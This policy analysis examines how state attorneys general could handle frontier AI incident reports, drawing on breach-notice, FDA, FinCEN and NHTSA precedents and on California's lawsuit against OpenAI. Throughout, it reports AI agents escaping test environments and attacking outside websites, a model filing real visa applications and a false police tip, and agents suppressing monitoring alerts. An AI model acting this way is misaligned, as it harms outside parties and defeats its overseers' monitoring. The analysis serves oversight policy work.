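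The objection is strongest against requiring every business that uses AI to report. Without a clear definition of an incident, cautious businesses would report every malfunction and others would report nothing. The objection is weaker against voluntary reports, because officials can often check them with a developer. If Hugging Face had filed a report on July 16, an official could have asked each frontier developer whether it was running a hacking test. That check is less useful for an open model, because its developer may know nothing about the incident and the business running the model may be the only source.

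Without a new law, DIGIT could improve voluntary reporting in New York by adding questions for victims and business users to its public form. Requiring business users to report would probably take legislation, because the amended RAISE Act requires reports only from developers.

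## What do the incident reports that attorneys general already receive show?

State attorneys general are new to reports about frontier AI, but some have handled data breach notices for more than a decade. A data breach occurs when someone obtains personal information from a business or public agency without permission. In California, Washington and Texas, an organization must notify the attorney general as well as the people affected if a breach involves enough of the state's residents. Washington publishes enough about its notices to show what an attorney general's office can learn from them.

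### How a breach notice works

Whether the attorney general receives notice of a data breach depends mainly on how many state residents it affects. California and Washington require notice when a single breach affects more than 500 residents. The Texas Attorney General's *Texas Data Breach Act*, a guide for businesses, puts the Texas threshold at 250.

The information must also be of a kind the law covers. Washington's list includes a name combined with a Social Security number, full date of birth or medical records. It also includes an email address combined with its password. A company may need weeks to find out which files an intruder copied, but it doesn't have to judge how dangerous the breach was.

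| | California | Washington | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents affected | More than 500 | More than 500 | 250 or more |
| Deadline for telling the attorney general | 15 days after notifying residents | 30 days after discovering the breach | 30 days after determining that it occurred |
| What the office receives | An online form and a sample of the notice to residents | The number of residents, or an estimate, and a copy of the notice to them | An online form, including the number of residents notified |
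| What the office publishes | A list of the sample notices | The notices, daily statistics and an annual report | A list of recent breaches |

These deadlines are long compared with those for AI incidents. Suppose a company discovers a breach on March 1, 2027. It must notify Washington's attorney general by March 31. In California, it must notify residents by March 31, but the attorney general might not receive the sample notice until April 15. California tightened its deadlines only recently, and Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements* dates the current ones to January 1, 2026. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 768* cut that state's deadline from 60 days to 30.

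California's form is the oldest of the three. *California Attorney General Launches On-line Breach Reporting Form* (Borowick, 2012) says it asks for the sample notice and details such as the date of the breach. Washington added a standard web form in 2021. The *2024 Data Breach Report* (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2024) says the form made notices more accurate and complete, although some organizations still weren't using it.

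Notices still often arrive with facts missing, and the facts can change months later. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.255.010* (2023) lets an organization estimate the number of people affected and requires it to update its notice if it did not know a required fact when the notice was due. SB 53 allows an AI developer to amend its report but does not require it to. Washington's rule seems better for a short deadline, because the attorney general's office gets an early warning without having to rely on the first version.

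The corrections can be large. The Washington State Attorney General's Office first counted 4.06 million notices to residents for 2023, then raised the figure to 4.52 million. Its press release on the 2024 report, *Data breach notices sent to Washingtonians over past year exceed state's population*, put the 2023 total at 4.8 million.

All three states also let the public see much of what companies report. Anyone can read the notices on the Washington office's website. One entry shows that a breach exposed the driver's license or state ID numbers and birth dates of 717,781 residents. National Law Review's *Texas Breach Notification Law Amended, Changes Effective September 1, 2021* explains that Texas must post each breach within 30 days of receiving the notice, but removes the entry after a year if the company has not reported another breach. The AI laws do not provide for public lists like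 these.

### What Washington learns from about 200 notices a year

Washington's attorney general has published an annual breach report since 2016. The 2024 edition covers notices from late July 2023 to late July 2024. The 2025 figures below come from WilmerHale's *Washington Attorney General Publishes First Data Privacy Report* (2026), and the latest figures come from the attorney general's office's *AG's annual Data Breach Report recommends stronger protections for Washingtonians' personal information*.

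| Year | Breaches reported to the attorney general | Residents affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 286 | 6.5 million |
| 2023 | 178 | 4.5 million |
| 2024 | 279 | 11.7 million |
| 2025 | 209 | More than 8 million |
| 2026 | 197 | More than 3.5 million |

The office measures "residents affected" by adding up the notices organizations send to residents, so a person affected by three breaches counts three times. That is how the 2024 total could exceed the state's population of about eight million.

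The office has received between three and six breach reports a week. Most of the breaches are fairly small. In 2024, only 25 of the 279 affected more than 50,000 people, and two affected more than a million. One of those two, at the cable company Comcast, accounted for more than a quarter of all notices residents received. An official could find the biggest breaches in minutes by sorting the reports by number of residents affected.

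The office receives enough reports of similar events that it can also see patterns. Ransomware, in which criminals lock an organization's data and demand payment, caused 41% of the reported breaches in 2024. It caused 86 of the 197 breaches (44%) in the latest report, according to KIRO 7's *Data breaches hit Washington 197 times in latest attorney general report* (2026). About three quarters of the latest breaches exposed Social Security numbers.

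The attorney general uses the reports to argue for changes in the law, with mixed success. In 2019 the legislature passed a bill the office had proposed, which widened the definition of personal information and shortened the deadline to 30 days. In 2024 the office asked legislators to shorten the deadline to three days and to extend the law to taxpayer identification numbers, and to names combined with the last four digits of a Social Security number. Two years later Attorney General Nick Brown was still asking them to add both kinds of information.

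In its latest report, the office also proposes that organizations using AI be required to tell residents when an AI agent accesses their personal data without permission, according to Law360's *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access*. Such a rule could cover a break-in that injures nobody, which the frontier AI laws mostly leave out, but only if the agent reached personal data.

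### From a notice to an investigation

It is much harder to find out what happens after a notice arrives. The 2024 report sorts breaches by cause, industry and type of data but does not count the investigations, lawsuits or settlements that followed, so readers can't tell what share of notices lead to an investigation. WilmerHale does describe breach enforcement as a continuing priority for the Washington office, which has specific authority under the breach law.

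Attorneys general can penalize organizations that fail to notify people of a breach. Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Chart* lists the Texas penalty as up to $100 per person per day, with a limit of $250,000 per breach. A company that failed to notify 1,000 people could reach the limit on the third day. The limit is small for a large company, and it is the same whether the breach affected 3,000 people or three million.

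Some organizations don't report even under a well-established law. HIPAA Journal, a health privacy publication, describes several ransomware attacks on California healthcare facilities that nobody reported to the state's Department of Justice, although the attackers had probably obtained residents' data. Attorney General Rob Bonta responded with a bulletin reminding healthcare organizations of their duty to report.

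A ransomware attack on a hospital is hard to hide because it can disrupt care, and patients notice. An incident inside an AI developer may have no outside witnesses. If hospitals can overlook or ignore a duty to report even such visible attacks, a lack of AI incident reports would be poor evidence that no incidents had occurred.

### Do breach notices reduce harm?

Washington's case for faster notice is that people who learn of a theft early can limit the damage, for example by freezing their credit. The state Attorney General's Office acknowledges that it has little recent data on Washington residents and relies on older national research.

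A 2006 survey for the Federal Trade Commission compared victims of identity theft by how quickly they discovered it. Among those who took six months or more, 30% had to spend at least $1,000, compared with 10% of those who found out sooner. Only 32% of the late discoverers resolved their problems in ten hours or less, compared with 69% of the others.

These differences are large, but the survey does not show that early discovery caused them. A sophisticated fraud may take longer to notice and also cost more to repair, no matter when the victim discovers it. People also discover identity theft without a breach notice, such as by spotting an odd charge on a bank statement, so the figures do not isolate the effect of notices.

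The office also quotes a 2011 paper by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, according to which losses are 21% lower when consumers detect identity theft within a week and 65% lower when they detect it within a year. The two percentages must be based on different comparisons, since quicker discovery should save more. The office doesn't explain the comparisons, which makes the figures hard to use as an argument for a three-day deadline.

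All of this evidence concerns notices to victims, who can then protect themselves, not notices to the attorney general. An AI incident report goes to officials, so any benefit depends on what they do with it. The yearly totals also can't show whether reporting to the attorney general helps. A fall in reported breaches could mean better security, fewer attacks or more companies failing to report. Washington's wider definition of personal information, in force since March 2020, would by itself have raised the count.

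### Colorado's duty to report discrimination

Colorado nearly provided a more direct precedent. Its 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, which help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. It required developers and the organizations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system unlawfully disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as race or sex. It also required both to notify the attorney general of discrimination, and developers had to report known or reasonably foreseeable risks of it too.

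No company ever had to send such a notice. The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026. Alston & Bird recount that the governor and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have received the notices, had both urged lawmakers to make the act less burdensome. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued Weiser to block it. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, Weiser confirmed after the suit that the attorney general's office would not enforce the original act that summer.

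Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act, on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, lists reporting to the attorney general among the requirements the new law removed in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

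The repeal is weak evidence about whether attorneys general should receive AI reports, because legislators removed the reporting duty together with the duty of care, the risk management programs and the yearly impact assessments. Critics had attacked the act as a whole for stifling innovation. Legislators also kept the attorney general as the sole enforcer. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

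CFO Dive reports that xAI argued the term "algorithmic discrimination" in the old act was unconstitutionally vague. Whether or not a court would have agreed, the objection matters for incident reporting because a developer can't reliably report an event that it can't recognize. A company that finds a gap between the loan approval rates of two groups may need a statistician and a lawyer to decide whether it has found discrimination. The frontier AI laws present a similar problem because they use the term "loss of control" without defining it.

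### Where the comparison breaks down

Data breaches are common, and officials understand them well. Washington's attorney general's office sorts them into three categories: cyberattacks, thefts or mistakes, and unauthorized access. Even so, six of the 217 cyberattack notices in 2024 lacked enough information to identify the method. Frontier AI incidents have no such settled categories, and the state forms don't ask for a cause.

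Breach reports and AI incident reports also differ greatly in number. An office that receives 200 similar breach reports a year can tell that ransomware is the leading cause and notice when that changes. If the AI laws produce two or three reports a year, the office will have too few to identify trends and will have to learn by studying each case in detail.

Breach laws also give companies less reason to hide an incident from the state than the AI laws do. A company that notifies the attorney general of a breach also sends letters to hundreds or thousands of residents, any of whom might complain to the office or call a journalist, so it gains little by keeping the breach from the state. An AI developer doesn't have to notify anyone affected by a critical safety incident, and if a model deceived its monitors without harming anyone, there may be nobody to notify.

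Some attorneys general see the most serious AI dangers as partly a federal responsibility. In *AG Brown and bipartisan coalition call on Congress to protect Americans*, from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, Brown and 25 others urge Congress to establish federal oversight, citing the potentially catastrophic harm from systems that escape human control.

The number of people affected may be the hardest part of the breach system to copy. An official can put aside a notice about 600 stolen passwords and start with one about three million Social Security numbers. A report that a model deceived its developer contains no such figure, so someone has to understand what the model did before deciding how urgent the report is.

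## How can a small office avoid being overwhelmed by reports?

In August 2025, when California's attorney general was still due to receive the reports, the state Department of Justice estimated that the work would cost about $1.1 million in fiscal year 2025–26 and $2 million a year after that (Assembly Committee on Appropriations, 2025). The money would have paid for outside consultants and eight positions in the department's Consumer Protection Section. The department said it could not cover the cost without a new appropriation.

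The eight staff would have been attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. Besides reading reports, they would have worked on investigations and lawsuits. None of the listed positions was for someone who studies AI models, so the department was presumably counting on the consultants for that.

In September, after legislators had moved the reports from the Department of Justice to Cal OES, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the department's cost figures and gave none for Cal OES. A senator who read the analysis before voting would not have learned from it what handling the reports would cost Cal OES.

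### How many reports could eight people handle?

The estimate does not include an expected number of reports, so any calculation needs assumptions. These are rough guesses, and a reader can replace them:

- Four of the eight people work on incoming reports. The others run the website, provide support or handle lawsuits.
- Each of the four works 1,700 hours a year after holidays, leave and training. That makes 6,800 hours, of which 800 go to the yearly summary and other fixed duties, leaving 6,000.
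- Sorting a developer's report takes four hours, including a call to the company. Sorting a report from the public takes half an hour.
- A full investigation takes 600 hours, or about a third of one person's year.

The number of reports is even harder to guess. If the trigger is narrow, five a year from developers seems like a high estimate. The Governor of California's November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If developers had to report all of those near misses and some milder ones, a hundred reports a year is a reasonable estimate. Ten thousand reports a year from the public would mean one for every 4,000 Californians.

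| Reports the office reads | Number a year | Hours spent sorting | Hours left | Investigations the staff could finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports, narrow trigger | 5 | 20 | 5,980 | 9, so all 5 |
| Developers' reports, including near misses | 100 | 400 | 5,600 | 9 |
| The same, plus every public report | 10,100 | 5,400 | 600 | 1 |

On these figures, near misses would hardly strain the office. Going from five reports to 100 would take 380 more hours, about 6% of the available time, and the staff could still finish nine investigations. They would have to choose which nine to investigate, whereas with five reports they could investigate them all. At around 1,000 a year, near misses would become a serious burden, because sorting them would leave time for only three investigations. Reading everything the public sends takes much more time.

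The result depends heavily on how long an investigation takes, and 600 hours may be far too few. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the August 2026 hearing that outside firms were helping the company go through "billions of agent actions" after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to CalMatters' transcript. If a case like that took the state 3,000 hours, the staff could finish one in a year and nearly finish a second. A single bad incident could therefore overwhelm the office even if it had received only five reports.

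A small office can avoid being overwhelmed by having someone else investigate. GovAI's proposal for independent investigations would let state staff check findings instead of producing them. California may soon have more people qualified to investigate, because Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither bill is about incident reports, but an office with a consulting budget could hire these assessors and auditors.

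### Rules that keep reports out

Because of the computing threshold, only a small number of companies must report incidents, but the threshold also excludes some incidents at those companies. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that one of the models involved in the company's three accidental break-ins was not a frontier model, and asked whether the threshold should be lower now that less capable models were "also doing dangerous things". SB 53 would not have required a report about that model even if the model had injured someone.

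A revenue threshold saves much less work. The July 2025 draft used one to exempt start-ups from reporting, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses quotes the bill's supporters as saying that developers above the computing threshold spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training. Few start-ups can afford that. Those that can may have rich investors but no product to sell yet, in which case a revenue threshold would exempt them. California's legislators seem to have been right to drop it for incident reports. They kept one for the quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, which take more effort to write and read.

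The requirement that someone be hurt, or that losses be enormous, keeps out far more reports than either threshold. It excluded the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It also excluded an incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Reuters later linked that incident to OpenAI, as Mission Local recounts. If the estimate above is roughly right, the requirement saves the office about 380 hours a year but makes it give up 95 reports, which looks like a bad trade. The state's own advisers apparently want to change the requirement, since the recommendations California's governor released in November include expanding incident reporting. The Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting four outside experts and Cal OES, the office that would have to read the additional reports.

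A small office could receive almost no reports if it accepted federal reports in place of state ones. The text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack allows the equivalent federal rule to be a "guidance document", which may be voluntary. One candidate is the guidance on incidents during AI training and testing that three federal agencies published in October 2026. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this guidance covers near misses and incidents that affect nobody outside the developer. It is broader than SB 53 in that respect, but it is not mandatory. If Cal OES accepted it, the office would not have to read the reports, but it would depend on federal agencies to tell it about an incident at a company in its own state.

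### Rules that sort the reports that arrive

A short form lets the developer file before it understands the incident, and an official can read the report in a few minutes. But the four required items give the official little basis for deciding how urgent the report is, so the calculation allows four hours and a phone call. If the developer later amends the report, someone has to read it again and check whether the new facts change its priority.

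The offices are free to add a few more questions, which would probably save more time than they take. They could ask whether the danger is continuing, whether the model reached anyone else's systems, and whether the developer had seen the same behavior before. An engineer could answer each question in a sentence on the first day.

Separate deadlines sort reports by urgency before they reach the office. Because imminent dangers go to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, the receiving office does not need staff on duty at night. But every deadline depends on the developer noticing the incident. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police department heard about it in early October. Neither California's 15-day deadline nor New York's 72-hour deadline would have led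 to a much earlier report, because Anthropic was unaware of the incident for most of the delay.

Making it optional to read the public's reports is the crudest of these rules, but legislators wanted it because it could save so much time. Reading 10,000 public reports would take 5,000 hours, which is enough time for eight more investigations. An office that ignored them all, though, might miss the one report from a company that an AI agent had just attacked.

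As a compromise, the office could use software to choose which reports staff read. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the August hearing that the company's operations center sees about 90 billion events a day, which AI reduces to a few cases that need human attention. The center has 12 to 14 staff, who take weekends and vacations. If software could pick out the most promising tenth of the public reports, the office would spend 500 hours reading them instead of 5,000, and could finish eight investigations instead of one.

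Public reports would be somewhat harder to sort than a security center's computer logs. The logs come in a standard format, and the center can learn from past attacks, whereas the public would send descriptions in ordinary language, many of them wrong, about events with few precedents. The office would have to read a random sample of the rejected reports to find out what the software was missing.

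GovAI also recommends more reliable attribution of AI agents, which would especially help with reports from the public. If victims could tell whose agent had broken in, they could name the developer, and an official could call that company first instead of possibly having to call every developer.

Publishing one anonymized summary a year also saves the office from editing every report for release, and exemptions from public records laws spare it from answering requests for the reports. However, the office loses the help of outsiders, who might notice patterns that four busy officials miss.

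### Choosing what to read first

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats triage as a decision to make early. It names three design choices that "will ground how California manages risks for years to come": which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how to triage information about incidents. It also advises California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

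The two pieces of advice depend on each other. An office can rank reports only by the information in them, so deciding how to triage reports partly means deciding what goes on the form. The advice to start early also makes sense, because an office that changes its categories every year can't compare one year's incidents with the next. California has been slow. In August, seven months after the law took effect, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said his staff were still establishing standard procedures for responding to reports. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since gone to work at Cal OES, so the agency may at least know of the advice.

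A state could borrow categories from the federal guidance. Hoefer explains that the guidance separates cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target, from control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and compromises the limits its operator set. If an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, it is not a control incident. An official could use this distinction to send ordinary hacks to cybersecurity staff and control incidents to someone who understands models.

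Even with good categories, the office has to decide whether to rank reports by harm or by what they reveal about weak controls. Between May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. The report would rank near the bottom by harm, but an official looking for weak controls would want to read it the same day, because the model had repeatedly moved from a practice task to a live government website over several months.

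An office should probably rank reports first by whether the danger is continuing, since delay can lead to deaths, and then by how much it can learn from them. A harmless incident that shows a new way for a model to escape its limits seems more useful to study than a harmful one whose cause is already well understood.

### Overload and under-reporting in other industries

An office can have too many reports to handle and still receive too few of the ones it needs, as happened with medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports a year about deaths, injuries and malfunctions that may involve a device. Yet in a 1986 study of hospitals, Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found that less than 1% of device problems reached the FDA, and that the more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring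 hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. The 1% figure predates that duty, so it is weak evidence about hospitals today, but it shows how much a regulator can miss when the people who see a problem have no duty to report it.

The FDA also tried to save work by accepting summaries. For years it let some manufacturers send lists of known problems instead of individual reports, and it kept those lists in an internal database. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into that database since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the internal one received almost 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public database would have thought staplers were much safer than they were. The FDA ended the program in 2019. The state AI laws withhold more than the FDA did, since they keep every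 individual report from the public.

Bank reporting is the clearest example of overload. Banks and other financial firms must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury Department. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023. A bank can face a large penalty for failing to file a report but has little to fear from filing an unnecessary one, so it files when in doubt. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018. Among those that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

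The institute wants lighter rules, and its figure probably understates the value of the reports, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. Even so, the incentive to file defensively is real. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to report but not for reporting too much, so a vague duty to report near misses could have the same effect. There would still be far fewer reports, because thousands of financial firms file with FinCEN and only a few companies train frontier models.

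Car crash reports are closer in scale. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems, the most serious of them within a day. The agency first published the data a year later. About ten months of reports covered 392 crashes with driver assistance and 130 with automated driving, few enough for a specialist team to read. Comparing companies was harder, because some cars send crash data to their manufacturer automatically and others don't. A manufacturer with better data could look more dangerous because it knew about more of its crashes.

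NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. It gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and stopped requiring reports of minor automated-vehicle crashes unless the property damage was likely to exceed $1,000. The agency kept the reporting requirement and adjusted the threshold after four years of experience. California could similarly start with a broad definition of near misses and remove the kinds of report that prove useless. If the definition started narrow, officials would never see the excluded reports and would have no evidence for widening it.

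The crash reports also show how a quick, short report can mislead. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports to NHTSA in the following days left out the dragging. An official sorting those reports would have ranked the crash too low. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

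### California's first year

Cal OES has not said how many reports it has received. At the August hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any had come in through the portal. According to CalMatters' transcript, he described his office's work with OpenAI and Anthropic and said that the OpenAI incident did not meet the threshold, but he gave no number. Cal OES's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, does not give one either.

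The number of reports appears to be very small and may be zero. Snow told the committees that the break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models had come to light through "voluntary public disclosure". A count of zero would not settle Bauer-Kahan's doubt about whether anyone was complying with the law, because a developer that ignored the law would also have filed nothing. Snow also said that Cal OES had briefed developers on their reporting duties after the summer's incidents and planned more briefings, which suggests that the office saw a need to explain the rules.

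Quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments probably made up most of the reading in the first year. If five large developers each sent four, and each summary took a day to study, one person would need about 160 hours, or roughly a month, to read them all. An office with that workload has time to call each frontier developer and ask whether it has had an incident it decided not to report. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to answer, but a company that had disclosed its failures to the press would find it awkward to refuse.

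## What can an attorney general do when a developer reports, or fails to?

None of the three state laws makes it an offense to have a critical safety incident. If a developer loses control of a model and the model injures someone, SB 53 lets the state penalize the developer only for related conduct, such as failing to report the incident, ignoring its own safety framework or misleading people about the danger. If the developer reported honestly and on time, the attorney general may have no case under the act, however bad the injury.

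### Penalties under the three laws

Failure to report is itself a violation. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The office doesn't have to prove that the failure to report harmed anyone.

Illinois allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and New York's amended act has the same limits. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set them at $10 million and $30 million.

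These sums are small for a large frontier developer, which has more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Even $3 million is less than 0.6% of that. SB 53 also has no daily penalty, so a company that hides an incident for a year has arguably committed one violation. A developer that expected a report to bring lawsuits might decide that not reporting was cheaper. It would also have to consider the risk that an employee discloses the incident, because an attorney general who finds one concealed incident will probably look for others.

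SB 53 sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, but California's attorney general might be able to act against them under the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The attorney general could argue that a small developer breaks this law when it ignores its duty to report, and ask a judge to order it to file, which would be more useful to the state than the $2,500. The argument is untested, and the developer would reply that legislators deliberately spared small companies.

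### Working from a report

Suppose a large developer reports that a model running laboratory equipment got out of control and injured a technician. The form gives the attorney general only a date and a few sentences, so the useful next step is to read the company's published safety framework. If the company promised there that a person would supervise such experiments at all times, and nobody was in the room, it may have broken SB 53 even though its report arrived on time.

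Investigators can subpoena logs, staff messages and earlier test results to find out who was involved. They can also ask for the redacted parts of the framework. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but the developer must keep the full version for five years.

A false report can violate SB 53's separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption would probably cover an engineer's honest mistake on the second day, but it would not cover leaving out the injury.

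The reporting rules don't let the attorney general order a developer to stop using a dangerous model. The state has to persuade a judge to order it, usually under an older and more general law.

### Sharing reports inside one state

California's and New York's attorneys general depend on another office to forward reports. Cal OES must "strongly consider" trade secrets before forwarding a report, but because it only has to weigh them, it can still send a report that contains them. Trade secrets should also count for less when the recipient is the attorney general, whose investigators routinely handle confidential company documents, than when it is the whole Legislature.

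Before suing over a missing report, California's attorney general could ask Cal OES whether it had received one. The reporting section doesn't seem to forbid Cal OES from answering. The Illinois attorney general can check the office's own files.

Nor does California's attorney general have to tell Cal OES about an incident that only an employee has reported.

Even if a report is exempt from public records laws, its contents may become public once the state sues, because a complaint is normally a public document. A judge can seal trade secrets, but a fact doesn't qualify as one just because it would embarrass the developer.

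### Finding an incident that nobody reported

In the Hugging Face case, the crucial information came from the victim. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16, 2026. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Bonta alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks before that. If OpenAI's account is right, even a strict duty to report would not have produced a report before Hugging Face contacted the company.

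Employees can report what victims never see, and journalists sometimes connect an attack to a developer that hasn't acknowledged the connection. But an attorney general who hears of an incident this way usually knows only part of what happened and needs the company's records to learn the rest.

A subpoena is an attorney general's strongest tool for getting a developer's records, because the company has a legal duty to respond. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI after the break-in, "to little avail". An attorney general doesn't need proof of wrongdoing to issue a subpoena, but in practice has to know enough to suspect something and to ask for the right documents.

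The California investigation gives a rough idea of how many incidents go undisclosed. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the 80 may have been trivial, and the two counts may use different definitions of an incident. Even so, the gap is wide for a company that had published more about its failures than most of its competitors.

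### Bonta's investigation of OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served a subpoena on September 30. His office said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Law360's headline, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, suggests that other authorities had already subpoenaed OpenAI.

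Attorney General Rob Bonta already had unusual leverage over OpenAI because the company began as a nonprofit and California's attorney general supervises charities. When OpenAI reorganized in 2025, his office investigated for a year and a half and negotiated concessions, including a promise that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a POLITICO report, describes a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. An attorney general would need a different source of leverage to get the same promises from a developer that had never been a charity.

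Bonta alleges that OpenAI, in response to the subpoena, refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it sent a "smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. But OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

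### What the California suit claims

Forty-seven days after serving the subpoena, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

The competition claim rests partly on Bonta's allegation that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. He says the company removed safeguards from experimental models and tested them in an environment it knew to be flawed. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety.

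A public nuisance is an interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Bonta argues that agents that can break out and attack outside systems endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. He says the targets besides Hugging Face included foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

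OpenAI could argue that a nuisance requires more than a danger of future attacks. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, a real but limited intrusion. The other attacks in the complaint weaken OpenAI's argument because they suggest a continuing problem. How many of the 80 incidents reached anyone outside OpenAI could matter a great deal to this claim, and Bonta says the company has withheld that sort of detail.

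The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying that the company "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight or safety procedures".

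Pusateri objected that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also listed what the company had done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

### Why not SB 53?

The most obvious claim under SB 53 would have been that OpenAI failed to report the break-in. That claim would have been awkward to bring because a senior Cal OES official had told legislators in August that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, and OpenAI's lawyers would have quoted him.

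The act's rule that large developers must follow their own safety frameworks looks like a better fit, since Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news story, the complaint alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring that its framework called for. The alleged false assurances about oversight also resemble the misleading statements that the act forbids.

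The state could still use SB 53 indirectly in the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, so the state can base a claim on a breach of another statute.

The most likely reason Bonta led with the older laws is what a court can order under them. SB 53's enforcement section provides for a fine. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and for that he needs the Unfair Competition Law or the nuisance law. This reason is inferred from the remedies he requested, and he has not stated it himself.

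A later episode may be closer to what SB 53 requires developers to report. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the episode met the conditions of the act's deception clause, OpenAI had to report it to Cal OES. Whether OpenAI reported it is confidential, but Bonta's office could ask.

### How much could OpenAI pay?

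The total depends on what a court counts as one violation. The figures below assume that each violation counts against both defendants, for a combined $5,000 per violation. The 80 incidents and roughly 700 attacking agents come from Xinhua's account of the complaint, and the 17,600 actions by those agents come from Headwaters Wire's account.

| If one violation is | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
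| An incident in which OpenAI lost control of agents | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| A single action in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million |

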